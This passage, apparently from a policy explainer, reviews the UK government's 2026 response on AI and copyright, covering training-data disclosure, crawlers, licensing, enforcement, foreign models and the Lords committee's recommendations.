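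Large developers could tolerate this more easily than small ones, because they already trained their models abroad. A British start-up that adapts an existing model with specialist data usually does the work in the UK, where it needs a licence for any copyright material it copies. Kendall offered the sector money instead, including £500 million for a new unit to build British AI companies and £1 billion for public supercomputers that start-ups could use free. This would help with computing costs, but a start-up would still have to find and pay the owners of its training data.

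## Did peers get the transparency they had asked for?

They did not. When ministers published their report in March 2026, no UK law required AI developers to disclose the copyright works they had trained on, and ministers did not propose one. They offered to work with industry on best practice instead. In May they gave no date for publishing it, and in October the chair of the Commons culture committee was still asking for a date.

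Ministers did respond on every subject that section 136 of the Act had set them.

| Subject | What ministers proposed | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training material | Best practice, with no legal duty for now | Wide agreement on the principle, none on the detail |
| Technical measures, including crawlers | Best practice, and help for tools the market develops | The tools are changing quickly, and industry should lead |
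| Developers' access to data | More evidence on a narrower exception; a marketplace for cultural collections | The effects of any exception are uncertain |
| Licensing | No intervention | Too little evidence that the market needs it |
| Enforcement | No regulator; more work on what stops owners enforcing their rights | Cost, and overlap with EU rules |
| AI systems developed abroad | No change to copyright law; more monitoring | Companies might withdraw models; courts are still deciding |

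Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, wrote that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" to see how litigation, the economy and other countries' rules developed. This is a fair description of what ministers did about transparency, but a little harsh overall, because they were still considering a narrower exception.

Ministers probably still complied with the Act, since "We propose not to intervene" is arguably a proposal. They did least on systems developed abroad, although peers had won an explicit requirement for proposals on such systems under each subject. On disclosure, ministers proposed only that foreign developers take part in the work on best practice.

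### How much should companies disclose?

The UK government reported that more than 90% of respondents to the consultation agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material. Respondents disagreed about how much detail to require. Many in the creative industries wanted developers to disclose individual works, and the News Media Association asked for file names and the publisher each item came from. Technology companies preferred general, voluntary statements.

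Developers said listing individual works would be difficult, partly because they don't train on everything they collect. The Startup Coalition said software could not identify individual works accurately, so staff would have to check the results. It feared that start-ups could not afford these checks and that new entrants would leave the market.

Some respondents suggested a compromise in which companies would publish a list of their datasets, and a copyright owner who suspected a specific breach could ask for details about individual works. They compared such a request to a subject access request, which people can use under data protection law to find out what information an organisation holds about them. The compromise would spare companies from cataloguing every work and, like Baroness Kidron's amendment 49D, would give the detail only to copyright owners. Ministers described the suggestion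 in their report but gave no opinion on it.

They had little evidence on cost. One respondent from the creative side thought companies would "merely be keeping a record of what they are doing already". Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, said that documentation was not an undue burden with the right tools, and that well-documented datasets were also the most downloaded. But people who put a dataset on Hugging Face want others to use it, so they have a reason to document it well. A company with a private dataset doesn't have that reason, and may have to create records it never kept.

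A government working group on transparency, held in late 2025, did not settle the matter. Participants generally agreed that disclosure should be "meaningful and actionable". Some wanted developers to keep detailed records for copyright owners to consult, while others thought this too burdensome for small firms.

Ministers wanted to see how other countries' rules worked before deciding. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including who owns them, whether they contain copyright material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Neither set of rules had been running for long, so it made sense not to copy them yet. That was a weaker reason to have no duty at all, because 49D allowed ministers to settle the detail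 later.

### Crawlers

The UK government found that most major AI companies already published information about their web crawlers, but in varying detail and with no legal requirement to do so. The January package and amendment 49B would have made this compulsory, but Kidron dropped the rules on crawlers from 49D, the version that won the most votes in the Lords.

Voluntary information about crawlers is useful only if they identify themselves accurately, because a publisher can't block a crawler by name if it uses a false one. The News Media Association complained that some developers disguise their crawlers as reputable bots or human readers, switch between internet addresses and get round the tests that websites use to keep machines out.

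After the consultation, technical tools improved without legislation. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, launched a service that blocks AI crawlers by default and lets site owners allow them for particular purposes. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that writes technical standards for the internet, was also revising the robots.txt system so that a site could accept search engines and refuse AI training. This would give publishers much of what the January package's requirement for separate crawlers was meant to achieve. But the group had not agreed on how to treat retrieval-augmented generation.

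Other tools attach the owner's wishes to the work itself. A photographer can put a "do not train" notice in an image file, and it should stay there when someone copies the picture to another site, but social media platforms often remove this information when people upload files. The European Commission was studying a central register of works whose owners had opted out. Developers could use it to check material they already had.

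Ministers thought the market should lead and that they should encourage good practice. They kept regulation "under review". They also suggested that if Parliament created a narrower copyright exception, following good technical practice could help a developer show that it had obtained works lawfully. This would give developers a legal reason to respect copyright owners' wishes, but only under a new exception that many owners don't want.

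Owners cannot use any of these tools to find out what companies have already copied. A newspaper that blocks a crawler today still does not know which of its articles were used to train last year's models.

### Licensing

On licensing, ministers did roughly what both industries had asked. UK Music and techUK, which disagreed about most things, both wanted companies to negotiate licences without new legislation. But creative organisations also asked the government for a transparency requirement instead, because they expected it to lead to more licensing. Ministers left licensing to the market but did not require companies to disclose this information.

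The market for licensing material to AI companies was growing, though mostly for large copyright owners. News publishers made 68% of the deals announced between March 2023 and February 2025, picture companies 14% and academic publishers 7%, according to University of Glasgow research cited by the UK government. OpenAI's deal with News Corp was worth an estimated £40 million a year, and smaller news deals reportedly brought in about £4 million. Many deals gave AI companies access to restricted or private material that they could not easily have copied from the open web.

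Several groups representing individual creators said their members could not license their work to AI companies. Some authors do get a share of their publisher's deal. HarperCollins reportedly asked authors for permission to license their books for $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. British collecting societies were developing a joint licence for AI training that could help authors without such a publisher, but they had not launched it when ministers reported.

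Ministers also promised the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where museums and other institutions could sell or license digital copies of their collections. Twelve cultural institutions had joined a pilot, which ministers hoped to have running by summer 2026. The exchange would mainly give developers more data, and would not help a novelist whose book is already in a dataset.

### No regulator

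The Act required ministers to consider enforcement by a regulator, and they looked at three existing ones. The Information Commissioner's Office had no role in copyright and no funding for one. Ofcom, which regulates communications, would have needed new powers from Parliament. The Competition and Markets Authority could impose rules on the most powerful digital firms, but not on a whole sector. It was then consulting on whether to make Google explain how it uses publishers' content in its AI search results.

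The UK government decided not to create a new regulator or give the job to an existing one, though it would reconsider if Parliament passed laws on transparency or related matters. It said that regulation would be expensive and that developers selling to the EU already had rules to follow. The second point could equally support regulation, since a company that has prepared a disclosure for the EU could give the same one to the UK at little extra cost. The point would count against regulation only if the UK asked for something different.

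It makes some sense not to appoint a regulator before there are rules for it to enforce. But in June 2025 Chris Bryant had dismissed a transparency requirement without enforcement, and nine months later his government proposed best practice, which is neither required nor enforced.

Copyright owners therefore still have to go to court. Ministers called the existing system effective and pointed to the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court, where people can bring claims of up to £10,000 without a lawyer and with little risk of paying the other side's costs. This helps a photographer whose picture turns up on a company's website, but is much less help with AI training, because the photographer has to prove that the company copied the picture, and usually that it did so in the UK.

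Ministers' own report contained evidence of this problem. It quoted Getty Images, which said after its case against Stability AI that it had spent millions of pounds pursuing "only one provider". Getty also asked governments for stronger transparency rules. Ministers promised further work on what prevents copyright owners from enforcing their rights but set no deadline.

### A changed argument about foreign models

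When Peter Kyle opposed amendment 49D in May 2025, he told MPs that Britain did not have the extraterritorial reach they imagined. In March 2026 the UK government accepted that Parliament could get round this by making compliance with British rules a condition of selling an AI service in Britain, as it does for medicines and cars. The EU does the same with its transparency rules, which cover models trained anywhere.

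Ministers now objected instead that such conditions would be complicated to enforce and would probably need a regulator, and that companies might hold back their models if the rules were too burdensome. These are reasonable objections to applying British copyright law to all foreign training, which could force a company to license billions of works after the fact. They are less convincing as objections to requiring disclosure alone, which had not driven the leading developers out of the EU.

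The courts may still apply British copyright law to some foreign models. Getty failed to persuade the High Court to do so because Stability's model contained no copies of Getty's pictures, but a German court found that an OpenAI model had retained song lyrics from its training data. A British judge could reach a similar conclusion about another model if claimants could find out enough about it to make their case.

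### What the Lords committee wanted

The cross-party House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) on 6 March, twelve days before the government's report. Baroness Keeley chaired the committee. Its members included Viscount Colville, who had supported Kidron throughout, and Lord Knight, who had sided with ministers in the last vote to save the bill.

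The committee did not think copyright law was out of date. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), from a society for technology lawyers, summarised the committee's view that the threat to creators came from unlicensed use of their work and a lack of transparency. Pinsent Masons (2026) reported that the committee wanted ministers to strengthen licensing, transparency and enforcement "within the existing framework". Kidron had complained that this policy was missing from the consultation in December 2024.

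Wiggin's *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* lists five main recommendations from the Communications and Digital Committee. The committee asked the government to rule out an opt-out exception for commercial data mining, create a mandatory transparency framework, build a fair licensing market, protect against digital replicas and harmful imitations of an artist's style, and support British AI models. On transparency, it wanted more detail than the summaries that EU law requires. It also called for a clear policy decision within 12 months.

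Ministers used the committee's report to justify a policy with no deadline, although the committee had asked for a decision within a year. On 18 March Liz Kendall said that, as the committee had recognised, "it will take time to get this right", according to Piracy Monitor's *UK Parliament de-recommends copyright protection exception for AI, policy work ongoing* (2026).

The UK government's formal reply, *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026), followed on 15 May. Ministers did not rule out the exception. The law firm Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* explains that they confirmed developers need a licence to use copyright works unless an existing exception applies. That confirmation was close to the statement the committee had requested, but it only described existing law.

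On transparency, ministers said they would keep watching other countries and publish a review of the ways creators can control their work online, including best practice on disclosure. They gave no date for the review, though they planned a consultation on digital replicas for the summer and an interim report on labelling AI content for the autumn. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) says ministers were cautious because industry was divided and disclosure could be costly for small companies or push training overseas. The argument about training moving overseas is weak, because a duty like the EU's or Kidron's applies wherever a company trains its models.

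Keeley welcomed the government's change of mind about the opt-out but said best practice would not be enough. In Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), she argued that "only a mandatory framework" would put companies on an equal footing. A voluntary code can leave the companies that follow it worse off, because they invite lawsuits and requests for payment that less open competitors avoid. She also suggested that ministers could require transparency from the AI companies that receive money from the government's Sovereign AI Fund. This would not need an Act of Parliament, but it would affect only the British companies that took the money, which include few of the developers that peers had been worried about.

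### Waiting for the review

The 2026 King's Speech, which set out the government's bills for the new session, contained no AI legislation, as the law firm Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026) noted. The government was therefore unlikely to introduce a disclosure duty soon.

In April *Protect creators' rights*, a petition by Edward Phelan, a member of the public, called for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, in enough detail for creators to identify their own. This was much like the main duty in 49D. The petition passed 10,000 signatures in August, which obliged the government to respond, but it was far short of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate.

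The government replied on 27 August that it was still considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. The review would help it decide whether it had a role at all, and it would consider a statutory duty as part of that work. Ministers were no closer to adopting one than they had been in March.

By then it was unclear who was in charge. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had broken up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that peers questioned this decision in July. Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, which World IP Review covered under the headline *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* (2026). Narayan worked across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation,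 Science and Trade, which had answered the petition. The minister for the creative industries, Ian Murray, was in a third department.

Dame Caroline Dinenage wrote to Murray on 13 October on behalf of the Commons culture committee. She asked six questions, starting with which part of government was now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the review of creators' control would appear, and when the government would launch the consultation on digital replicas it had promised for the summer. She wanted answers by 30 October. As of early December, the committee does not appear to have published a reply, and the government does not appear to have published the review.

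### How this compares with the amendments

Amendment 49F would have required ministers to give Parliament a draft transparency bill by June 2026. June passed with no draft bill and no date for the review. Even under the amendment, ministers would not have had to take the draft any further, so companies might still have been no closer to disclosing anything.

Amendment 49D would have made more difference. It would have required ministers to produce draft regulations imposing a disclosure duty on companies by September 2026. Three weeks before that date, the government told petitioners it had not decided whether to impose one. The regulations would still have had to go through Parliament, and companies would have needed time to prepare, so authors might not have received any information by December, but they would at least have known what companies would have to tell them.

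The novelist in Leeds can read the summaries that companies publish under EU and Californian law, but those probably won't show whether a company used her book. She can write to the company and ask, though under British law it can refuse to answer unless a court orders it to.
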